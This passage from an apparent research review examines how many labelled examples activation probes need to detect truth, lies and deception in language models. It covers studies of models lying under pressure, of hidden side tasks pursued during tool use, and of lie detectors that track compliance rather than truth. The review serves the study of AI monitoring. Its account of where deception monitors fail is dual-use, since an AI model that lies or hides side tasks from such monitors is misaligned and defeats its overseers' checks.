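The validation examples add 4,100 labels, ten times the 410 in the smallest training set. Liu and colleagues used more labeled examples from the training tasks to decide how many heads to keep. They don't report whether they chose the heads again for the small training sets, using preliminary probes fitted to only ten examples per dataset. If they reused the heads from the full-size run, the 410-label probe also benefited from tens of thousands of other labels. The result is good evidence that 410 labels are enough to fit a direction once a researcher knows which heads to use, but not that they are enough for the whole procedure.

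The curve also levels off at a low accuracy. If 410 labels left the mass-mean probe one percentage point short of a 70.5% ceiling, the Gaussian learning curve would put the effective dimension at only about 14, although the chosen heads together can output several thousand numbers. Most of the errors more likely came from differences between the training and test tasks, which more examples of the training tasks would not remove.

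Labels from the test datasets themselves made more difference. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from all eight, the logistic probe rose 9.8 percentage points to 79.1%, while the mass-mean probe reached only 71.6%. Some of the logistic probe's gain may have little to do with truth. On XSum, a set of news summaries, it rose from 64.0% to 90.2%, but GPT-4 had written only the false summaries, so the probe could have learned to recognize GPT-4's style. Without the two summary datasets, the overall gain is 6.2 points. The comparison between ten and 800 examples covered only transfer to new tasks, so it doesn't show how many labels the probe needed to reach 79.1%.

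Probes trained on a single dataset transferred much worse. A logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions and 54.4% on the other eight datasets. The mass-mean probe's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 50.7%, which is close to guessing. A researcher who saw only the TruthfulQA results would have concluded that these probes had plenty of labels.

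Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples per dataset only on LLaMA-2-7B-chat. That model is now several generations old, and a probe may need a different number of examples on newer models. Even among models of that period, the mass-mean probe's transfer accuracy varied, from 73.9% on LLaMA-2-13B-chat to 77.1% on Mistral-7B.

### A handful of dishonest answers

Someone who monitors a deployed model may have thousands of records of normal behavior and only a few confirmed lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes in this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Their positive examples were dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, a benchmark that uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes and then pressures it to answer differently. They kept only questions the model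 had answered correctly without pressure, so a false answer was unlikely to be an honest mistake.

They varied the number of dishonest answers in the training set and compared balanced sets with sets that contained 340 honest answers. With one to ten dishonest answers, using all 340 honest answers raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 across the five best of their 13 probe designs. With 50 to 150 dishonest answers, the gain was 0.007. They found the same pattern when they trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect spam, with 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives. The gain was 0.045 with one to ten spam emails and zero with 50 to 150.

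A short calculation for a mass-mean probe gives a similar pattern. Suppose there are *p* positive and *q* negative examples, with noise of variance 1 in each dimension. The variance of the estimated mean difference is then 1/*p* + 1/*q* per dimension. A balanced set of *n* labels would give 4/*n*, so the unbalanced set is as informative as a balanced set of

*n* = 4/(1/*p* + 1/*q*)

labels. Ten positives and ten negatives count as 20 labels, and ten positives with 340 negatives count as about 39. Even an unlimited supply of negatives would raise the figure only to 40. Extra negatives are therefore worth at most a doubling of the balanced set. A doubling matters when the learning curve is steep and hardly at all when it is flat.

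This comparison is only indirect, because Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test mass-mean probes. The closest design they tried averages the positive activations and the negative activations separately, then scores a new activation by how much closer its direction is to one average than to the other. They also tried probes that learn which tokens to weight most heavily, logistic probes, and probes on features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

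The count of one to ten includes only the positives. A researcher who uses all the negatives has 341 to 350 labeled answers. In practice, negatives may take almost no work to label if a model is nearly always honest and a few lies mislabeled as honest do little harm. On MASK, however, labeling an answer as honest requires the same comparison with the model's stated belief as labeling it as dishonest.

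For spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write additional positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these examples raised AUROC by 0.026 in the five best designs. It also raised recall, the share of spam that the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, by 0.104. Doubling the number of real positives helped about as much. Probes performed worse with ten or twenty times the original number of positives than with modest additions, especially when there were very few real examples. Some generated emails were very similar to one another, and the probes seemed to learn the generator's style. The researchers did not run this test for dishonest answers.

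Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed each probe's settings in advance for their main results, so the small label counts don't leave out extra labels used for tuning. But they chose the five best designs by their test scores, and a researcher with three positives couldn't know which designs those would be. The test examples also resembled the training examples. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by just 0.012 and lowered recall by 0.031.

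### Still improving at 153,000 conversations

At the other extreme, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on conversations labeled by whether the assistant's last reply is a knowing falsehood. The evidence that a reply is false usually appears earlier in the conversation. They built about three quarters of the examples by adding follow-up questions, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to existing datasets, with a truthful or a false reply. This makes labels easy to produce, and an automated audit estimated that only 0.74% of them were wrong.

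Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probe on SHADE-Arena, which is very different from the training data. In SHADE-Arena, a model works through a task with software tools, and in half of the runs it also has instructions to carry out a hidden second task. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The probe had to separate steps taken after the hidden task began from all other steps.

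Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 3,000, 6,000, 15,000, 39,000 and 152,980 conversations, drawing equally from 28 families of data. They tested four probe designs on three large models, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra. Going from 39,000 conversations to the full set raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and model, and in nine of them the 95% confidence interval for the increase excluded zero. They concluded that the probes had not reached a limit.

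The evidence that more training data helps is weaker for linear probes. The linear design averages the outputs of six linear probes, each on a different layer. Almost quadrupling the training data raised its AUROC by 0.003 on Qwen3.5-397B, 0.007 on Kimi K3 and 0.004 on Nemotron-3 Ultra, and only the Qwen interval excluded zero. The largest gain, 0.175 on Kimi K3, came from a small neural network. The linear design has about 24,600 weights on Qwen3.5-397B, so 39,000 conversations already outnumbered its weights.

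A shortage of labels also doesn't seem to explain the linear design's weakest result. On Kimi K3 with the full training set, its AUROC was 0.89, while two designs that combine information across layers and tokens reached 0.98. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the linear design caught 16% of the steps after the hidden task had begun, and the better of the other two caught 65%. The linear design had gained little from the last 114,000 conversations, so changing the design was a far better use of effort than labeling more data.

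This result can be reconciled with the flat curve from 2024. Under the Gaussian model, raising AUROC from 0.950 to 0.954 adds about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Liu and colleagues described two accuracies as comparable, and those could have differed by that much. Hollinsworth and colleagues' smallest training set had 3,000 conversations, so their experiment doesn't show how probes perform with tens or hundreds of labels.

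### Which probes do best with little data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurements of small training sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, several of which involve judging whether an answer or statement is true, at 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. At each size, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors and small neural networks. They then added probes on sparse autoencoder features to the options and checked whether the chosen probe did better on the test set.

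On average it did not, at any training size. This is a fairly strong negative result, because a small set of meaningful features ought to help most when there are few labels. With plenty of data, logistic regression most often did best. The five ordinary methods did not include a mass-mean probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have been better with two or ten labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues counted labels unusually carefully, including those used to set the penalty, as Perez and colleagues recommend. With three or fewer examples, they chose each method's settings by its performance on the training examples. With 4 to 12, they repeatedly left out two examples and tested on those. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, and with more than that, they held out a fifth of the data. The main labels missing from their count are those used to choose the layer, which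 they picked by its average performance across all the datasets. Tyagi and Heimersheim later used the same layer for their spam probes, so they too benefited from labels they didn't count.

Changing the text before recording the activation made more difference than changing the classifier. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the last token before the model would answer. They compared this "prompted" probe with an ordinary one on a version of GPT-4o, testing for harassment, violence, film review sentiment and whether the model's own answers to obscure factual questions were correct.

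The prompted probe generally needed the least data, and its advantage over the ordinary probe was greatest when labels were few. This is likely because the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the final token, so the probe doesn't have to learn from the labels how to separate it from everything else in the passage. The extra text requires some computation but no additional labels.

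When labels are few, the best alternative to a probe is often the model's own answer, which needs none. Tillman and Mossing found this a strong baseline for most of their tasks, though all their probes did substantially better at judging factual answers once they had enough training data. They kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, so probes may need more labels on questions that the model answers inconsistently. Adding 1 to 32 labeled examples to the prompt did not improve the model's own answers, and made them worse at detecting harassment and violence.

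*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives a rough figure for how many labels a linear probe needs to match the model's own answer, although it covers environmental, social and governance-related content rather than truth. Across four models and these three types of content, a probe with 100 labels matched the model's answer in 8 of the 12 combinations, and one with 250 labels did so in 11.

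In the experiments behind these curves, Tillman and Mossing found that a strong L2 penalty (λ = 1,000 in the penalized loss) worked best for logistic probes on ordinary activations. A penalty that strong can bring a logistic probe close to the mass-mean direction, depending on the scale of the activations, but they did not test mass-mean probes.

Tillman and Mossing were more positive about sparse autoencoders than Kantamneni and colleagues, but much of the disagreement is about which tokens the probe uses. Tillman and Mossing's best autoencoder probe took each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, while their ordinary probe used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 datasets, and the autoencoder probe beat the last-token methods on 19.6% of them. When they also let the ordinary probes combine information from several tokens, that share fell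 to 8.7%.

### The learning curves side by side

Few of these experiments show how many labels are enough. Where possible, the table gives the smallest number of labels with which a probe matched another result, such as its own accuracy when trained on far more data. "Same kind" means the test examples came from the same kind of data as the training examples.

| Study | Task and model | Probe | Unit on the axis | Smallest adequate number | Test data |
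|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Correct answers; LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Logistic and mass-mean | Examples per dataset, from 41 datasets | 10 (410 in total), plus 4,100 validation labels | New tasks |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Dishonest answers; Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Logistic and others, but not mass-mean | Dishonest answers, with up to 340 honest ones | No fixed number; they consider 1 to 10 promising | Same kind |
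| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Spam; Gemma-2-9B | Logistic and others, but not mass-mean | Spam emails, with up to 1,750 legitimate ones | No fixed number; they consider 1 to 10 promising | Same kind, and text messages |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Falsehoods and hidden tasks; three large models | Average of six linear probes | Training conversations | Not established; small gains up to 153,000 | New tasks |
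| Tillman and Mossing | Correct answers, harmful content and sentiment; GPT-4o | Logistic, with and without an added question | Positive examples, with equally many negatives | Varies by task; fewer with the added question | Mostly same kind |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 classification tasks; Gemma-2-9B | Logistic and four other ordinary methods | All training labels, including those used for settings | Varies by task, within a range of 2 to 1,024 | Same kind |
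| *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* | Environmental, social and governance content; four models | Linear | Training labels | 100 to match the model's own answer in 8 of 12 cases | Same kind |

Averaging these numbers or drawing a curve through them would be a mistake. A "10" means 410 training labels in the first row, but it can mean 350 in the second and 20 in the fifth. The tasks also differ in ways that a count doesn't capture, and *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) attributes a probe's data requirement to coverage.

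All the rows concern labels used to fit a direction from scratch. They provide no direct evidence about how many labels it takes to determine the sign of a direction that an unsupervised search has already found.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The most useful experiment would compare three methods on the same statements as the number of labels varies: a logistic probe, a mass-mean probe, and CCS with labels used only to set its sign. None of the studies above does this, and no other study that does has been found. Marks and Tegmark tested all three kinds of probe, but they varied the training datasets and model size, not the number of labels. Liu and colleagues varied the number of labels but left CCS for future work. Burns and colleagues published a learning curve for CCS, but they varied the number of unlabeled pairs.

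The nearest substitute is linear artificial tomography (LAT), another unsupervised method that Tillman and Mossing tested. LAT subtracts the activations of training examples from one another in pairs and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Tillman and Mossing then used labels only to choose the direction's sign, picking the one that gave the higher AUROC on the training set.

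With little data, LAT did about as well as the prompted probe. It then leveled off below the model's own answers, while the supervised probes kept improving. This would be expected if a few labels are enough to determine the sign of LAT's direction and more labels don't improve it further. Tillman and Mossing also tried using the labels to find the direction, by including only differences between examples of opposite classes, but this helped little or not at all.

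LAT is still an imperfect guide to CCS, because it doesn't use contrast pairs. The same training set also supplied the activations for the search and the labels for the sign, so reducing the number of labels made the search worse too. A researcher with ten labels could run the search on thousands of unlabeled examples, so the left end of the LAT curve may underestimate what an unsupervised search and ten labels can achieve.

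A researcher can partly reconstruct the missing comparison for a given set of statements by finding how many labels a logistic regression probe needs to match a CCS probe, whose performance barely changes with more labels once its sign is settled. This works only if both results come from the same model, statements and test set.

Published averages can't be used as the flat line, because the accuracy of CCS varies too much between datasets, as Schouten and Bloem found. A logistic probe might need only a few labels to overtake CCS on a dataset where CCS is 54% accurate, but may never overtake it where CCS is 99% accurate.

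A logistic curve is a better substitute for a mass-mean curve, at least under a strong penalty, but the two can differ when there are many labels. Liu and colleagues found that the mass-mean probe was 1.2 percentage points better on new tasks, while the logistic probe was 7.4 points better when the training data included examples from the test datasets. A curve for one probe therefore can't show which would be better on a new set of statements.

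## Why the number changes with the model and the statements

Some tasks need several times as many labels as others, even with the same type of probe and the same way of counting labels. Ankush Checkervarty measured this difference in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (October 2026). The probes monitored conversations for high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. None of the experiments involved truth.

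### How far labels on one kind carry over to others

Checkervarty trained linear probes on 10 to 590 labeled conversations written by four language models, usually with eight random draws at each size. It tested the probes on 14 other sets of conversations. Four sets covered high-stakes situations, four covered harmful replies, and six covered instruction following, including needless refusals and replies that answer an earlier question again. Most results come from Gemma-3-27B-IT, and three smaller models served as a check.

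To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

AUROC(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*)/(1 + (*n*/*m*)^−*k*)

where *L* is the level at which the curve starts, *U* is the level it approaches, *k* is its steepness and *m* is the half-gain size. When *n* equals *m*, the probe has made half of its total gain. A curve that rises from 0.5 toward 0.9 with a half-gain size of 22 reaches 0.7 at 22 labels. That is not the same as having enough labels. If *k* is 1, the probe needs 198 labels to make 90% of the gain.

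The median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. The monitored property and the test set together accounted for 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The probed model, the model that wrote the data and how detailed its prompt was together accounted for less than 10%.

One possible explanation is that instruction following is harder to learn. To test this, Checkervarty trained probes on only the kind in the test set, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without the tested kind. The table gives medians. Its figures for mixed training differ from 22, 22 and 164 because they come from a narrower set of curves.

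| Property | Training conversations | Half-gain size, tested kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Share of the gain without the tested kind | AUROC on other kinds after training on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Synthetic | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction following | Real | 17 | 75 | 51% | 0.59 |
| Harmful replies | Synthetic | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful replies | Real | 9 | 20 | 76% | 0.75 |
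| High-stakes situations | Synthetic | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes situations | Real | 12 | 16 | 95% | 0.87 |

The three properties are about equally easy to learn from training data of the right kind, but they differ when the data is a mixture of kinds. If a mixture contains six equally common kinds and only one of them helps on the test set, five sixths of the labels don't help, and the researcher needs six times as many. If all six kinds are interchangeable, the mixture is as good as the tested kind alone. The median ratio of the mixture's half-gain size to that of the tested kind alone was 5.3 for instruction following, 2.1 for harmful replies and 1.2 for high-stakes situations. Checkervarty estimates that, on a logarithmic scale, coverage explains 79% of the gap between instruction following and the other two properties with synthetic data and 66% with real data.

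For one kind of instruction-following failure, the ratio was 32. If labels from the other kinds were merely useless, they could raise the ratio only to six, the number of kinds. Those labels may therefore have pulled the probe in a wrong direction, but the estimates for single test sets are very uncertain.

The ratio can be estimated roughly without drawing learning curves. With *K* kinds, and an AUROC of *T* when a probe trained on one kind scores the others, Checkervarty proposes

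ratio ≈ 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

This gives 1 when transfer is perfect and *K* when transfer is no better than guessing. It was within a factor of two of the measured ratio on 12 of 14 test sets with real data and 8 of 13 with synthetic data. Angles between directions were much less accurate predictors. The mean-difference directions of the different kinds were about equally close to perpendicular for high-stakes situations and instruction following, yet the high-stakes probes transferred well. Perpendicular directions can separate the same examples, as Roger's 20 CCS directions did.

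In the synthetic experiments, Checkervarty used a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labeled real conversations to decide when to stop training, so even a "10-sample" probe depended on hundreds of other labels. The 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves that rose at all, so the medians are much more reliable than any single value.

This result plausibly applies to truth as well, though that is an inference. It would explain why Liu and colleagues found ten examples per dataset about as good as 800. Ten examples from each of 41 datasets already cover 41 kinds of statement, and another 790 from each add no new kinds. Truth may behave more like high-stakes situations or more like instruction following, depending on how well labels on one kind of statement carry over to another. Researchers have studied this most closely for negation.

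### Negation and the second direction

Marks and Tegmark compared the axes that separate true from false statements in different datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B, the main axis for statements about cities also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. But true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and along roughly perpendicular axes for statements about cities and their negations.

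They suggest that two features produce these patterns, one that tracks truth in both datasets and another that tracks truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. The second feature might be the association between a city and a country, or how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

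Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth probes tracked only probability by training other probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely final words. These other probes were accurate on affirmative Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements are improbable. Probability therefore can't fully explain the truth probes' results, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements can still confuse probability with truth.

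Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into a simple model of an activation:

*h* ≈ *c* + *yg* + *ryu*

Here *c* is the average activation for the topic, *y* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *r* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is a general truth direction, and *u* is a polarity-dependent direction. True affirmative and false negated statements lie toward one end of *u*, while false affirmative and true negated statements lie toward the other.

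A probe fitted to affirmative statements finds *g* + *u*, while one fitted to negated statements finds *g* − *u*. Multiplying the two directions together gives

(*g* + *u*) · (*g* − *u*) = |*g*|² − |*u*|²

If *u* is longer than *g*, the result is negative, and the affirmative probe tends to rank negated statements backwards. If they are equally long, the directions are at right angles and the affirmative probe is useless on negations. As *u* shrinks, the directions align. This single model covers all three arrangements that Marks and Tegmark observed.

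Bürger and colleagues used least squares to estimate a general truth direction *g* and a polarity-dependent direction *u* at layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They used five topics in affirmative and negated form and tested the directions on a sixth. *g* was accurate on both forms, while *u* was accurate on affirmative statements and close to 0% accurate on negated ones. True and false comparisons of numbers separated only along *g*. Results varied by less than one percentage point across ten random subsets of the training data, so a shortage of labels was probably not limiting accuracy. The method requires knowing which statements contain a negation, which anyone can see from the grammar without judging whether the statements are true.

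The model also shows what more labels can and can't do. Suppose that *g* and *u* are perpendicular and equally long, with a combined length of 2, and that the effective dimension is 100. If the researcher centers each kind of statement separately, the Gaussian learning curve gives these accuracies for a mass-mean probe:

| Training labels | Affirmative test statements | Negated test statements |
|---|---|---|
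| 20 affirmative | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 affirmative | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 10 affirmative and 10 negated | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 500 affirmative and 500 negated | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Another 980 affirmative labels don't improve the probe's accuracy on negated statements, because they only make the estimate of *g* + *u* more precise. In a set balanced between affirmative and negated statements, *u* cancels and the probe learns *g*. But it then can't use *u* to classify affirmative statements, so it learns to classify them more slowly and its maximum accuracy on them is lower. If 90% of the labels are affirmative, the probe learns *g* + 0.8*u*, however many labels there are.

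Marks and Tegmark found the expected benefit from variety in real activations. Adding negated statements about cities to the training set improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even on datasets with a very different structure. The combined training sets were twice as large, so some of the improvement may have come from quantity rather than variety. But each original set already had more than a thousand statements, and the new ones mentioned the same cities and numbers.

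### Larger models and later layers

The relative lengths of *g* and *u* depend on the model. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The "larger" and "smaller" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on both sets of comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the two larger models.

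Those models date from 2023, but Bao and colleagues found a similar trend that extends to Llama 3.1. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. Transfer succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard. In the more capable models, logistic regression, a mass-mean probe, a support vector machine and a small neural network gave almost the same results.

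The evidence that a larger model needs fewer labels for a single kind of statement is less clear. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer examples of spam. In Checkervarty's experiments, the choice among four models explained only 1% to 2% of the variance in half-gain size, compared with 7% to 9% of the variance in the level the curves approached. However, these figures exclude flat curves, and the smallest model barely learned instruction following. A reasonable reading is that a more capable model mainly improves how well labels for one kind of statement transfer to others, and therefore the level a probe can reach.

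The choice of layer can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth axes for statements about cities and for their negations were opposed in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned. In April 2026, Poulis and colleagues measured this more closely by fitting probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe for affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new affirmative statements about cities from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

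The lengths of the two directions account for this. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture from 2024, based on layer 12 of a closely related model, describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Bao and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B at about this depth, so probes at a later layer might have transferred better.

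A researcher who labels only affirmative statements can't detect this problem. Mallen and colleagues' rule picks the earliest layer that does almost as well as the best one. If the validation set contained only affirmative statements about cities, the rule would pick an early layer, and adding more statements of the same kind would increase the researcher's confidence in that choice.

The best layer also depends on what the statement requires. Truth directions for simple facts appeared in earlier layers than those for equations or for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information that the first probe did not use.

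Poulis and colleagues attribute the weak results on harder equations to the number of steps needed to check them. Probes trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. However, each arithmetic probe had only 700 training labels for its 4,096 weights, and the researchers did not vary the number of labels, so a shortage of labels may be part of the explanation. They tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the limits may differ in larger ones.

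### Changing the token or the prompt

Researchers who record activations at the full stop assume that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. Marks and Tegmark tested this by replacing activations from a false statement with activations from a true one and measuring the effect on the model's answer. The two smaller LLaMA-2 models gathered the information at the full stop. The largest did so for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. At a token where the activations for true and false statements are closer together, a probe needs more labels and has a lower maximum accuracy.

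Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trained two logistic probes on the same labeled statements but changed the text format and the token at which they recorded activations. The statements were true and false claims about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations. For the first probe, they recorded activations at the end of each bare statement. For the second, they put the statements into an assistant's replies and recorded activations at the marker that ends the assistant's turn. They tested both probes on correct answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave as an ordinary assistant and false answers that it gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The first probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and the second 0.90.

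Instructions in the prompt can also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that follow the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were nearly perpendicular, and in some layers a probe fitted to bare statements did much worse when the question was present. Labels collected under one prompt may therefore be of little use under another. The question can also help a probe work on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to statements about cities when the question was absent, but when the prompt asked for a judgment, they reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities and their negations and conjunctions.

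Adding a relevant document to the prompt has a similar effect. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested four models with fact-checking articles, film synopses, legal bills and other contexts. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false answer from the activation for a true one, once with the document and once without it. The two difference vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers, became much more similar in the middle layers, and then either stayed similar or moved apart again. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were closest at around layer 15. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than documents that agreed with it.

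These angles probably overstate how much the underlying direction turns, because each vector comes from one statement and contains noise. Two measurements of the same direction will be about 60 degrees apart in a high-dimensional space if half of each vector's squared length is independent noise. The difference between contradictory and supportive documents is more informative than the angles, though contradictory documents might also make the activations noisier.

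Varying the prompt template affects unsupervised methods more than supervised ones. Mallen and colleagues replaced their single template with a random mixture of at least ten for each dataset. They measured how much of a performance gap each method recovered, where 0% means doing no better than a probe that reproduces the model's errors and 100% means matching a probe trained on correct labels. On Mistral 7B, the mixture reduced recovery from 67% to about zero for CCS, which is unsupervised, but raised it from 63% to 70% for logistic regression, which is supervised. Ending every template with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", brought CCS back to 52%.

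### Labels that don't match what the model knows

A probe can only find information that the model has. Suppose that a model has no information about 30% of the statements in a dataset, and that a perfect probe would be 98% accurate on the rest. The highest possible accuracy is then

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.836

The unknown statements also slow learning. Their activations add noise to the estimated means but no difference between true and false, so the average difference shrinks to 70% of its size. By the same reasoning as for random labeling mistakes, 100 labels are about as useful as 49 on statements the model knows. More labels can make up for the slower learning, but they can't raise the accuracy ceiling.

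A model's mistaken beliefs lower a probe's measured accuracy more than ignorance does. If a model represents 10% of false statements as true and 10% of true ones as false, a probe that detects these representations with 98% accuracy agrees with the correct labels only 88% of the time. The probe may still be an excellent guide to what the model represents.

Wrong labels in the test set can flatten a curve in the same way. For two of Checkervarty's test sets, one on tool use and one on harmful replies, probes stopped improving at the smallest training sizes under each of five prompts for generating data. A language model that audited the labels rejected about a fifth of the contested examples in the first set and a sixth in the second. The curves had reached the limit the labels allowed, so their flatness was not evidence that the probes had learned everything they could.

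For this reason, some researchers remove statements that the model classifies incorrectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked Gemma-2-9B whether each email was spam and kept only the emails it classified correctly. They counted an answer as correct if it was even slightly more probable than the wrong one, so some uncertain cases remained. A probe may need more examples on an unfiltered dataset than it did in their results.

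When nobody can check the answers, filtering is impossible and the labels have to come from easier questions. Mallen and colleagues tested this situation with 96 "quirky" models, which answer truthfully for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". They made these from eight language models and 12 datasets. They defined difficulty differently for each dataset, for example by the size of the smaller number in an addition problem or by how obscure a city was.

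Probes trained on Alice's easy questions were tested on Bob's hard ones, so both the difficulty and the model's truthfulness changed. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on correct labels reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, and one trained to predict Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 when graded on the correct answers. The best method therefore recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. Logistic regression and mass-mean probes on single activations recovered 68% and 69%, and CCS recovered 54%.

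Part of the remaining shortfall appears even with correct labels on hard questions, which gave an AUROC of only 0.87. This suggests that the models did not know some answers or did not represent them linearly. The further drop to 0.79 probably comes from training only on easy questions with truthful answers, rather than from missing information in Bob's activations, since a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts reached 0.86. Mallen and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so they did not test whether a larger set of easy questions would narrow the gap.

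Unlabeled data of the wrong kind can also make a probe worse. When Mallen and colleagues ran CCS on all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's, the share of the gap it recovered fell from 54% to 15%, even though they used correct labels on Alice's questions to set the sign. The larger set had more unlabeled pairs, but it mixed prompts in which the model answered truthfully with prompts in which it did not.

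### What accompanies truth in the training set

Negation is one case in which a second feature agrees with truth in the training set and disagrees with it elsewhere. Von Klinski and colleagues looked for others in Llama 3.3 70B by testing probes from earlier research. In one test, the prompt required an answer in square brackets, and the replies were a correct answer in the wrong brackets and an incorrect answer in square brackets. A probe that tracks whether a reply follows instructions will score the incorrect answer higher.

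Nearly all the earlier probes did so, and the size of their training sets made no visible difference:

| Training data | AUROC when truth and compliance conflict |
|---|---|
| One pair: "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.046 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.032 |
| City and translation statements with negations, as assistant replies | 0.105 |
| City, translation and chemical-symbol statements with negations, plus questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly | 1.000 |

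For the last probe, which was their own, they added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labeled each reply by whether it was factually correct. A reply that follows this instruction is false, so these examples counteract the link between compliance and truth in the rest of the training set, just as negated statements cancel *u*. They also added a third topic, chemical symbols, but another topic of ordinary statements seems unlikely to turn an almost complete reversal into a perfect score.

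Von Klinski and colleagues designed the added questions with the compliance test in mind, so the perfect score is weak evidence of general reliability. A better test placed correct and false answers after the same role-play prompt. On that test, the earlier probe in the third row had an AUROC of 0.885, and the new one had 0.976. The probe with 129,776 training replies scored 0.901, so its large training set had some use but did not remove the dependence on compliance.

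There are probably other accompanying features. On Gemma 4 31B, another research group's probe was almost perfect on the compliance test and on similar tests for text probability and a character's beliefs. But it scored only 0.171 when correct and false answers followed the same character prompt. None of the three tested features seems to explain that reversal.

### Which causes more labels can cure

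More labels of the same kind reduce random error in the estimated direction, but they don't change the direction that the estimate converges to, how well the best direction can separate the statements, or which kinds of statement the training set contains.

| Cause | Effect on the learning curve | Do more labels of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| A large effective dimension | Slower rise | Yes |
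| Random labeling errors, or unknown statements, in the training set | Slower rise | Yes |
| Several kinds in the training set that don't help one another | Slower rise, by up to about the number of kinds | Yes, if the new labels cover every kind |
| A layer or token where truth is hard to separate | Slower rise and a lower ceiling | Only with the slower rise |
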